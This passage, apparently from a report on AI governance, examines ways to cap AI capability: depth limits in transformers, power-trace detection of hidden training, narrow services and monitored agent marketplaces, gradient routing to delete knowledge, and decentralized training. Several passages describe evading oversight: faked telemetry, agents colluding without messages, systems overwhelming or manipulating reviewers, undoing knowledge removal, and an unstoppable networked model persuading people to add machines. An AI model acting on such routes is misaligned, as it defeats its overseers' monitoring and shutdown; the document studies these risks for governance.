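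Small changes can also move a floor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates the floors of several training recipes when the text is fixed at 200 million tokens and compute is unlimited. Reusing the text many times, constraining the parameters so that the model doesn't just memorise it, and averaging the predictions of several models lowered the floor by the same amount as 5.17 times more text would have. This suggests that the Chinese room author's later comment was too pessimistic about how much better data could be used, at least where text is scarce. But the improvement came from applying familiar techniques to ordinary neural networks, and the proposal works only if such incremental gains are impossible.

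If a law fixed the architecture, developers could also get around the limit by improving the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the improvement in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with the improvement in training text between 2019 and 2025. They found more progress in the text, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

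### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Measured curves can't prove whether a ceiling exists, because a curve may flatten or start falling again beyond the measured range. Mathematics sometimes can. For example, whether a car can get from A to B on a map of one-way streets may depend on a chain of thousands of streets. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token, so it can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

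Theorists compare such a network with a class of circuits called *TC0*. These circuits consist of simple gates, some of which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers stays fixed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a circuit of this kind can imitate any transformer of fixed depth almost perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, TC0 circuits cannot solve the street-map problem for maps of every size, so neither can the transformer in a single pass.

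Adding parameters without adding layers hardly helps a transformer pass the limit set by its depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input, which is impractical. Developers could therefore use ever more compute on wider networks without passing the limit, which is close to what the Chinese room proposal describes. A shallow network could still be useful. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

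Unfortunately, the paper also shows that a transformer can solve the street-map problem with a little extra depth, if that depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The usual method finds which places are two streets apart, then four, then eight, so about 10 doublings cover a route of 1,000 streets and about 20 cover a million. A regulator could cap the number of layers, but there is an even easier way around the limit.

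When a model writes out its reasoning, each token goes back in as input for the next pass, so a hundred tokens of reasoning give it a hundred passes through the same layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For a question of 1,000 tokens, that means ten steps or some fixed multiple of ten. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

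The Chinese room post comes close to this problem. It suggests that, if the computer scientist Yann LeCun is right that language models alone won't reach general intelligence, a law might allow pure language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and ban the reasoning models of its o series. The post adds that it is rather late for such a law, and that language models may be able to imitate any program anyway. The theory suggests that the ban would have to limit how much any model writes before it answers, including inside a scaffold. The post also cites a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that somebody will take an approved system and remove the limits on its loops. A chatbot produces all its text in a loop, so removing the limits would mean letting it run for longer.

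The theorems are also limited as evidence about danger, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A model that fails on maps of a million streets may do well on a map of fifty. Multiplying long numbers and sorting lists are within TC0. On the other hand, a proof that some set of parameters can solve a problem doesn't mean that training will find those parameters. Nobody has proved the assumption that TC0 circuits are too weak for the street-map problem, although most specialists believe it.

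### Telling which method a chip is running

Even if someone found a useful kind of AI that stops improving at a fixed level, the government would still have to check that large computing centres use it instead of ordinary deep learning. The Chinese room post suggests that the permitted method might leave a recognisable pattern of activity on the chip, and that chips designed for it might be bad at deep learning. It proposes a contest to test whether the pattern can be recognised. One team controls the chip and decides what to run, while the other writes a program to identify the work from a few permitted readings. The first team then sees the program and gets a final chance to fool it, and a judge adjusts the permitted readings until the program works without exposing the operator's data.

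Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested a similar approach in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They tried to detect training runs from nine signals that the chip reports once a second, including its temperature, memory use and power draw. This requires no new equipment, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

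Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using power draw alone, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training stands out because each step ends with a parameter update, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power. Operators who disguised their training made it harder to detect but also somewhat slower.

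All the traces come from one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every machine. If the same accuracy held in a centre with 10,000 chips, a single round of readings would mislabel about 300 of them, though repeated readings could probably reduce that number.

The more important limitation for the Chinese room proposal is that the classifier identifies the kind of work, not the method. It recognises unfamiliar models by what their training has in common. A regulator would have to distinguish a permitted AI from a forbidden one while both are answering questions, perhaps on the same type of chip. That may be possible, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the architecture of neural networks from leaked physical signals. It would be easier if the permitted AI were trained very differently, as decision trees are, because the repeated parameter updates of deep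 learning would then be suspicious in themselves. However, a developer could run forbidden networks on ordinary processors that nobody monitors. The post's author admits this and hopes such processors will remain too slow to be worth using for some decades.

### More facts without better reasoning

The distinction between horizontal and vertical scaling has at least one real counterpart. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the kNN-LM, a language model with a large lookup store. For each position in a collection of text, the store holds a numerical summary of the preceding words and the word that came next. To predict a word, the model finds the stored positions most similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them with the neural network's own prediction. The model's owner can add facts by adding text to the store.

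In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested such systems on tasks ranging from judging the sentiment of a text to multi-step reasoning. The store helped where recall or a familiar pattern was enough, but the systems struggled when they had to combine several pieces of information into something new. Even with perfect lookup, they still failed to reach the correct answers. So a system's knowledge can grow a great deal while its reasoning hardly improves, much as hoped in the post.

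But the store works alongside a neural network, and its owner can replace that network with a better one. The 2019 paper reports that the method works with any neural language model and can significantly improve its predictions, so a component that cannot reason made the whole system stronger. A dead-end AI with an enormous memory could do the same for an unrestricted model connected to it. A law that certified the dead-end AI would therefore also have to control what people connect to it.

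## Does dividing an AI into narrow parts keep the whole weak?

Some researchers want many narrow AI systems instead of a single general one, because a narrow system is easier to test and may lack the abilities that make a general one dangerous. This limits capability only if developers can build strong systems that really are narrow, and if those systems stay limited after people connect them.

### Bounded services

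Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the book-length case for narrow systems. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do one kind of job. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translation is the usual example. The system takes in a text, returns another text and stops, and it needs no plans for the world beyond the document.

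A service needs a narrow job, but it can still know a great deal. Drexler expects an excellent translator to draw on deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering. Bostrom's stunting, by contrast, would make the machine itself less able.

Drexler gives several reasons to expect services to be safer than a self-improving general agent. A finished service doesn't have to contain the machinery for developing AI, so its makers can test a stable product before they release it. Developers who optimise a system for one task also cut whatever doesn't help with that task, which leaves the components no spare capacity for planning to take over the world. And a component cannot use or pass on information it never received. Bostrom worried about how much an AI might infer from facts about peptide chemistry, but Drexler thinks inference has limits, and that nobody could work out a Wikipedia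 article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

The argument from optimisation has weakened, because competition has so far favoured general systems. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the best systems in any one field are now general ones. The best programming models, for example, also know about Roman history and home cooking. When developers want a specialist, they typically take a general model and train it further. The argument from missing information is also weaker for language models, which train on so much of the web that little information is missing from their training data.

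Drexler never meant the whole collection to be weak. In a slide from his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he explains that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can acquire whatever ability its users ask for, and CAIS sets no ceiling on capability. He claims that people can control a powerful collection of services more easily than a powerful agent.

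### Narrow skills that need broad training

Michaud and colleagues asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. They used an artificial task in which each input is a string of ones and zeros, made up of four switches followed by 64 data bits. Each switch has its own set of four data bits. If only one switch is on, the right answer is the *parity* of its four bits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If all four switches are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16 of their bits. The network is given only the strings and the answers, so it has to learn which bits matter.

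The 16-bit task is easy for a network that can already do the four small ones. For example, if the four sets have parities 1, 0, 0 and 1, two are odd, so the total is even and the answer is 0. Without the small skills, the task is very hard. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four, and partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has identified 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time.

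Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the small tasks and the large one. Of these, 27 learned the large task within two billion examples, typically in the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the large task alone learned it within two billion examples. Of 40 networks with only one hidden layer, 19 learned the large task from the mixture, and they took much longer. This fits the idea that the first layer computes the small parities and the next one combines them.

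The researchers call their task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car can learn to drive without first training on a large body of text. Their experiment proves that broad training is sometimes necessary, but it doesn't show that this is common. When it is necessary, anyone who wants a narrow system has to build a broad one first, and someone then has to guard or delete the broad one.

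### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If each skill had its own *neurons*, the small units that make up a layer, a developer could delete the unwanted ones. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, then deleted the neurons that mattered least. After they had deleted as many as they could without ruining the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. The two skills overlapped, by an amount that varied a lot between networks.

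They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task alone, while minimising

loss + λ × Σ ‖θ_g‖

where ‖θ_g‖ is the overall size of the parameters belonging to neuron g, and λ (here 0.001) sets how heavily size counts. This penalty favours shrinking some neurons to nothing over shrinking all of them a little. After this treatment and another round of deletion, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they removed.

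They also compared deletion, which engineers call *pruning*, with distillation. In one test, they sought a small network that recognises handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit network with two layers of 1,200 neurons took fewer examples than distilling a new network from it or training one from scratch. Only pruning reliably got the network below 25 hidden neurons. In another test, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of code, the pruned model predicted Python better than models they trained from scratch or distilled from a Llama model with eight billion parameters. However, the pruned model had an advantage because Meta had already given it general training.

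The Python test provides little evidence about safety. After moderate retraining, pruning random components worked about as well as pruning those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate part of the model for Python. The test also didn't measure what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so a small model that programs well may have kept many other skills.

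Their paper ends with the question of whether a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills or comes mostly from a single general procedure. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to transfer a few of them to a specialist that performs just as well, but if most of the ability comes from one procedure, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

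### Choosing where a skill will go

Developers can decide during training where a network will store a skill, instead of searching for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. In the flat-price model, one sale produced a correction of 0.25 to w and 0.005 to b. If the developer multiplies the first correction by 0 and the second by 1, that sale changes only b, so anything the model learns from it is stored there. The method is named after the *gradient*, a list of how strongly the error depends on each parameter, which engineers use to calculate such corrections. In a large network, the developer sets aside a small region, lets texts on a forbidden subject change only that region, and deletes the region after training.

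Leaving the forbidden texts out of training would be simpler, but a filter will miss some of them. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing can work despite missed texts, through an effect they call *absorption*. Once the reserved region has learned something about the subject, it also helps to predict unlabelled texts on it. This reduces the error on those texts, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the subject. In one experiment, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the internal state of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

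The removal test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories were forbidden because they mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories were unlabeled, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, including "virus" and "influenza", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units at first harmed general ability more than virology, raising the model's loss by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages and by 1.69 on virology texts. Thirty-two steps of ordinary training repaired much of this damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology texts, as somebody trying to restore the knowledge might. Its loss was still 0.18 higher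 than before the deletion on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary pages, increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. Some of the removal therefore survived, but retraining on two texts is a very mild attack.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper mostly by Anthropic staff and research fellows, improved the method. The earlier version blocks the error signal on its way back through the network, which disturbs the corrections to other parameters and still lets some forbidden material through. *Selective gradient masking* calculates every correction as usual and then discards the unwanted ones. It treats three kinds of text differently:

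| Training text | How the model trains on it | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forbidden | Normal run, but corrections outside the reserved region become zero | Reserved region only |
| Labelled as harmless | Run with the reserved region switched off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Ordinary training | All |

Switching the region off during training on harmless text prepares the rest of the model to work without it, so deleting the region at the end does less damage.

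Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. The reserved region in each block of layers contained one of the 32 *attention heads*, the units that use information from earlier tokens, and 64 of 2,048 other units. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved regions, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although frontier models are thousands of times larger.

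They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. This raised the loss on biology more than filtering the training data did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. General knowledge suffered about as much as it would have with 5 or 6% less training compute.

The researchers then tried to restore the biology through further training. A model treated with RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject, was back to normal after 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model needed 92 million, the same as a model trained with the strict filter. That is about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training text, so the removal was more than superficial. Biology made up half of the retraining text, so the total came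 to about 184 million tokens, or 5% of the original run. Someone who has the parameters and enough biology texts can therefore undo the removal with that much training, unless the developer finds another way to make the model resist it.

All these results measure loss, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could put the missing knowledge in the prompt. A capable model without biology knowledge could still read a biology textbook or query another system that has that knowledge.

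### Experts that their owners can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from parts that different organisations can train and later withdraw. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a *mixture of experts*, an architecture in which each block of layers contains several interchangeable sub-networks (the experts) and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data.

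In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts with the same public model and adds one new expert. The owner freezes the public model and uses private data to train only the new expert and a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the expert suits. Because every expert was trained alongside the same public model, the experts can also work with each other. The developer combines them into one model and stacks their lists to form the router. The router scores each expert by multiplying its list, entry by entry, with the model's internal representation of the token and adding up the results. An owner can withdraw by having the developer delete the owner's expert and its list, which requires no retraining.

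Shi and colleagues tried this with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, program code and academic papers. Their largest model had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for each token. Across 31 tasks, adding the experts improved the public model's results by 41% on average.

Deleting an expert removes every parameter that its owner's data changed. This is a strong guarantee that the data's influence is gone, which the designers wanted for copyright and privacy reasons, but a weaker guarantee that the ability is gone. The public model learned from general web text, so it may still be able to program a little without the code expert. An owner can also withdraw an expert only from copies whose holders cooperate.

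FlexOlmo's combined model also outperformed its separate parts. On some benchmarks, training on any single private collection brought no improvement over the public model, but combining several experts brought significant gains. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the router's ability to choose different experts for each token and at each layer.

### What the parts can do together

The parity task gives a small example of how narrow systems could combine. Suppose four networks each learn one of the small tasks, and a fifth learns to find the parity of any four bits. If the first four send their answers to the fifth, the group can do the 16-bit task, which none of the 40 networks trained on that task alone learned. An inspector who tested the five networks separately would not find the 16-bit skill in any of them.

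*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general AI might first appear as a group of narrower agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) working together, which it calls a "patchwork AGI". In its example, one agent coordinates the work on a financial report and sends another to search for news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

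They think such groups make economic sense, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. Shared communication standards let agents find and call one another. A better coordinator could then suddenly make the whole network more capable without any change to the other agents. Human experts might fill the remaining gaps by doing small jobs for the network without setting its goals.

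People might not notice that a patchwork AGI had emerged, because no single system would cross a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

This is an argument rather than a measured result. The financial report is a modest example, since a single present-day agent with search and code tools could probably write it. FlexOlmo provides some experimental support, but its experts work inside one model and share most of their architecture, so its gains may not carry over to independent agents that exchange messages. Combining specialists also helps only if someone can break the task into pieces they can handle. Even so, Drexler agrees on the main point, although he is far more optimistic about narrow systems. He writes that stable, optimised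 components can form "fully general mechanisms", and that some combinations could behave in unexpected and harmful ways.

### Watching the connections

Drexler argues that people can inspect and restrict what passes between the parts without understanding how each part works. A system that organises food production would reasonably call services for cooking and delivery, but a monitor can raise an alarm if it calls one that designs neurotoxins. Developers can also make the use of an ability visible by providing it as a separate service. A system that trains with access to a good physics simulator gains little from developing its own, so people can log a call each time it uses physics.

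Tomašev and colleagues would put the agents in a controlled marketplace. An agent that runs code, for instance, could contact one that retrieves data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Each agent would have only the permissions its registered role requires. Automatic limits would take effect if a group of agents seized a large share of the computing power, created new agents unusually fast or suddenly did much better on benchmarks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating agents' visible interactions may be easier than aligning a single opaque mind.

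In the financial example, a gateway might let only numbers in a fixed format pass from the agent that reads filings to the one that runs code. This would block instructions that an attacker had hidden in a filing, but it would also block an explanatory footnote that the analyst needs. The basic difficulty is that every connection that makes the marketplace useful is also a possible route for harm. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human reviewers may not keep up with the number of requests, and that a capable system might overwhelm them on purpose or manipulate them. Careful checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so less careful agents may take its customers unless buyers will pay more for certified safety.

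Agents can sometimes coordinate without sending any message that a gateway could stop. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market.

The agents in a group may not be narrow. Tomašev and colleagues note that they could be copies of the same base model. An agent registered as a "data analyst" may then have all the coordinator's abilities, and its role restricts only what it is allowed to do. Selective gradient masking could narrow what the agent knows, but the gateway would still have to stop other agents from sending it the missing knowledge.

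A person can also combine the parts. If customers are allowed to query the four parity networks separately, they can work out the 16-bit answer on paper, so blocking the link to the fifth network doesn't stop them. The operator would have to look for suspicious combinations of requests from each customer, even when they are spread over several accounts. Tomašev and colleagues want to tie every agent to the verified legal identity of its owner, which would make it harder to hide behind multiple accounts. But the gateways and identity checks only apply inside the marketplace, so anyone who gets copies of the agents can connect them somewhere else.

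## How is one model spread over many machines, and does that slow its growth?

Developers also split one model's parameters across many machines, usually because no single chip has enough memory for all of them. Like the price model that Ana and Ben shared, a language model spread over thousands of chips gives the same answers it would give on one enormous chip. The split can still slow training, because the machines have to exchange numbers throughout and chips sit idle while they wait for data.

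### What each machine holds and sends

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate the gradient and correct the parameters. Developers can share out this work in several ways:

| Method | What each machine gets | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | One correction per parameter, in every step |
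| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the arithmetic inside each layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of successive layers (a *stage*) | Intermediate results going forward and error signals coming back, between stages |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture of experts | Each token's data, to its chosen experts and back |
| Context parallelism | Part of a long text | Attention data about that part, in every layer |

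Ana and Ben used pipeline parallelism. The 150 that Ana sent to Ben was an *activation*, an intermediate result that one stage passes to the next. Under data parallelism, each would hold both w and b and work through half of the sales, and they would average their corrections before updating w and b. This difference matters for preventing copying, because each participant holds the whole model under data parallelism but only a shard under pipeline parallelism.

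Large training runs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 chips with every method in the table except expert parallelism, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report by Pluralis Research, which develops ways to train models over the internet. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while machines in the same datacentre exchange tens of gigabytes per second.

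The chips also work in lockstep, so a single failure stops them all. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A datacentre can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy, but a network of home computers, where someone disconnects every few minutes, would make little progress between restarts.

### The same exchange over a home connection

Pluralis's model has 8.6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a full set of corrections takes up 17.2 gigabytes. Sending that once over a connection of 300 megabits per second takes about 7.6 minutes, and the usual averaging procedure moves roughly twice as much through each machine's link. In a datacentre, a whole training step can take less than a second. Sending 17.2 gigabytes in each of the model's 60,000 training steps would have taken 318 days, not counting the time for calculations.

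Pipeline parallelism avoids sending the parameters, but the activations are also large. Each stage of this model passes on 5,120 numbers per token, so a passage of 4,096 tokens produces about 21 million numbers, or 671 megabits at four bytes each. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum that Pluralis accepted from participants, the transfer would take 3.4 seconds. A typical machine in the middle of the model needed 0.28 seconds for its calculation, so it would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

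### Averaging less often

One remedy is to exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the group combines the results. DiLoCo, its successors and a related method called DeMo reduce data-parallel traffic by up to 500 times, according to *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Macrocosmos, another company that builds such systems. A 500-fold reduction would cut the 7.6 minutes per step to an average of about one second.

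However, *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) points out that these methods assume each chip can hold the complete model. This rules out home graphics cards for the largest models. It also means every participant ends up with a copy.

Pluralis combined infrequent averaging with pipeline parallelism. Several machines hold the same stage and average only with one another. They average their parameters instead of their corrections. Parameters change slowly, so a value from a few steps ago is still nearly right, whereas a correction is valid only for the step that produced it. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5% of their stage's parameters, a different 5% each time. Each parameter is therefore averaged once every 400 steps, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 400 compared with averaging everything at every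 step.

Each machine keeps training while the exchange runs in the background, so replacing its current value with the group's average would erase what it had learned in the meantime. The machine instead adds the difference between the average and the value it submitted to its current value. Suppose it submits w = 3.00 for averaging, and its own training moves w to 3.05 before the average of 3.02 comes back. The difference is 0.02, so the new value is 3.07.

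### Fewer numbers between stages

Pluralis shrinks the activations with *subspace networks*. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole model. Pluralis restricts these additions to about 51 directions out of 5,120, so their sum stays within those directions, just as a point that only moves along a tabletop stays on it and needs two coordinates rather than three. The sending stage subtracts the part of the total that the receiver can look up from the token itself, then sends 51 numbers from which the receiver reconstructs all 5,120. The error signals coming back use the same directions. This reduces the 671 megabits to about 7, which a 200-megabit connection can send in 0.03 seconds.

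The reconstruction is exact, but the model can no longer use the other directions, which may make it perform worse. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters this way, and its loss matched that of a centralised reference run. But Janson and colleagues found substantially lower accuracy than in uncompressed models trained on the same amount of text.

They also found that in a model with 150 million parameters and 1,024 numbers per token, about 250 directions carried 99% of the signal between stages, measured as the sum of squares. A fourfold compression would therefore lose little, but a hundredfold compression forces a model to use far fewer directions than it otherwise would. Their method learns a separate set of directions for each boundary between stages and adjusts them at every step. At 16-fold compression, the loss stayed within about 0.08 of uncompressed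 training, which corresponds to a perplexity about 8% higher. They are promoting a rival method, so their criticism of subspace networks also needs independent checking.

In the Macrocosmos design, the *residual bottleneck model*, a small network at the end of each stage compresses 4,096 numbers into 32, and another at the start of the next stage expands them again. Both networks are part of the model and are trained with it. Aboudib and colleagues tested the design on a two-billion-parameter model spread over eight chips. Without compression, the chips processed 7,530 tokens per second over a datacentre link of 10 gigabits per second, but only 609 over a link of 80 megabits per second. With 100-fold or 128-fold compression, they processed between 6,795 and 7,837 tokens per second over the slower link, so compression removed almost all of the slowdown.

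The effect of compression on quality is less certain. After 26 billion tokens, the model with 128-fold compression had a perplexity of 21.77, compared with 21.75 for the uncompressed one. But the compressed model used a newer rule called Muon to turn gradients into corrections, while the uncompressed one used the standard AdamW. In the same paper, uncompressed models learned faster with Muon, so Muon may have hidden some of the quality lost to compression.

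Similar methods work for context parallelism. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) report cutting attention traffic by over 95% in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, another Pluralis paper. They trained billion-parameter models on texts of more than 100,000 tokens over 300-megabit-per-second links, about as fast as a centralised system with 100-gigabit-per-second links.

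### Pluralis-8B

Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis used these methods to train the model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Over the 40 days, outside contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues describe the run and the system behind it, Agora. The code and a dashboard of the run are public, but the results below come from the company's own report.

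The model has 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. Each machine that holds parameters holds a single stage. Programs called trainers, which hold no parameters, pass data between these machines. A trainer sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage, receives the activations, forwards them to a machine in the second stage, and so on to the last. It then sends the error signals back through the same machines in reverse order. Trainers send more passages to faster machines and skip machines that fail. After 2,048 passages, which took about 50 seconds, every machine updates its own parameters and the next step begins.

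The error signals have to return by the same route because the weights of machines that hold the same stage diverge between rounds of averaging. If a different machine calculates the corrections, they no longer fit the activations that produced the error. In a test on a model with a billion parameters, letting trainers choose a new route back left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

A new machine's copy of its stage is out of date by the time it finishes downloading. The machine therefore receives averages for 400 steps without influencing them, then processes text for another 100 steps before its parameters are included. Machines joined 669 times during the run and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps.

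The run was only partly open to outsiders, and the report itself says that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis operated the first and last stages on 24 of its own machines and kept four more in each middle stage. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages. Outside contributors had about 60 places at any one time. Of the 612 clients that asked to join, only 208 ever got in, mostly because the run was full. The first and last stages made up 30% of the pooled computing power. If the company's 20 other machines were as fast as the 24 in those stages, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

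Agora processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the rated speed of its chips, it was 63% as efficient as a centralised H100 cluster training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. By that comparison, about 25 H100 chips in one room could have matched the whole network. Once the activations were compressed, bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference, but delay seems to have mattered. Machines with the shortest delays handled 98 passages a minute and those with the longest handled 58, although the distant machines also tended to have weaker graphics cards.

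Pluralis-8B's final training loss was 2.41. Pluralis says that this is within a small margin of a centralised reference run, but gives no figure for the gap. The reference run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, with a slightly lower loss than Pluralis-8B had at that point, so the gap at the end is unknown. The reference run also used the same compressed activations and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines and slow connections did little harm, but does not measure the effect of compression. An uncompressed model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters and might have reached a lower loss.

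### The size of the handicap

Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Pluralis's own measurement was higher, at 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, perhaps partly because its machines repeat some calculations to save memory. GPT-4 took an estimated 10^25 FLOP to train, about 400 times the lower figure, and the compute used in the largest training runs has kept growing about fivefold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

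The lost efficiency is a small part of this gap. A network that runs at 63% efficiency needs 1.6 times as much rated computing power for the same work, and leading developers, at fivefold annual growth, increase theirs by that factor in about three and a half months. A factor of 400 takes 3.7 years at that rate. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a network would have to work 130 times as fast as Agora did. That would take about 14,000 similar machines if adding them did not reduce efficiency.

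Bigger models are in one respect easier to spread over many machines. Doubling a model's width, the number of values it passes on for each token, doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation inside each layer, so the machines spend more time calculating for every megabit they send. Specialists call this the square-cube law because, if the batch grows in proportion to the width, the calculation grows with the cube of the width and the traffic only with the square.

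Other problems grow with size. More stages mean more trips back to the trainer, and more machines in each stage mean larger groups to average, whose members drift further apart. Pluralis therefore deliberately left the last stage short of machines, even though it was holding up all the others. The shared directory that the machines use to find one another became nine to ten times slower when contributors joined. In tests with a billion parameters, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of a group completed each round of averaging. Avraham and colleagues expect the balance to favour larger models, but their evidence covers only models of up to 8.6 billion parameters.

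### Compute that no single cluster has

Developers might accept this handicap to use chips they could never buy. Long, who also works at Pluralis, argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) that networks could eventually assemble far more computing power than any single company.

Volunteers alone would not supply enough computing power. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, briefly reached 1.2 exaFLOP per second in March 2020, when people lent it over two million devices for coronavirus research. A single company, Meta, planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, with a combined peak of around 350 exaFLOP per second. Bitcoin miners, however, earn money for their calculations, and they used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would draw at full power. Long therefore proposes *Protocol Learning*,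 in which people own a share of the model in proportion to the computing power they contribute.

The Bitcoin figure shows how much electricity people will pay for when they expect a profit, but it is weak evidence of how much of that power could train a model. As Long notes, mining involves no floating-point operations. Miners can also work almost independently, while every machine in a pipeline waits for others. The Bitcoin protocol pays miners in its own currency, whereas part owners of a model earn something only if customers want to use it. However, an open network can rent large clusters as well as use home computers, which cannot join a closed network. A successful open network might therefore consist largely of datacentres.

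### The No-Off Problem

If such a network trained a dangerous model, it might be impossible for any one party to shut it down. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. The model would keep running as long as enough machines to hold it stayed online, whereas a company can stop a model on its own servers by cutting the power. Shutting down the network's model would require participants to give up the income they earn from it and newcomers to turn that income down. A model that could influence people might also persuade them to contribute more machines.

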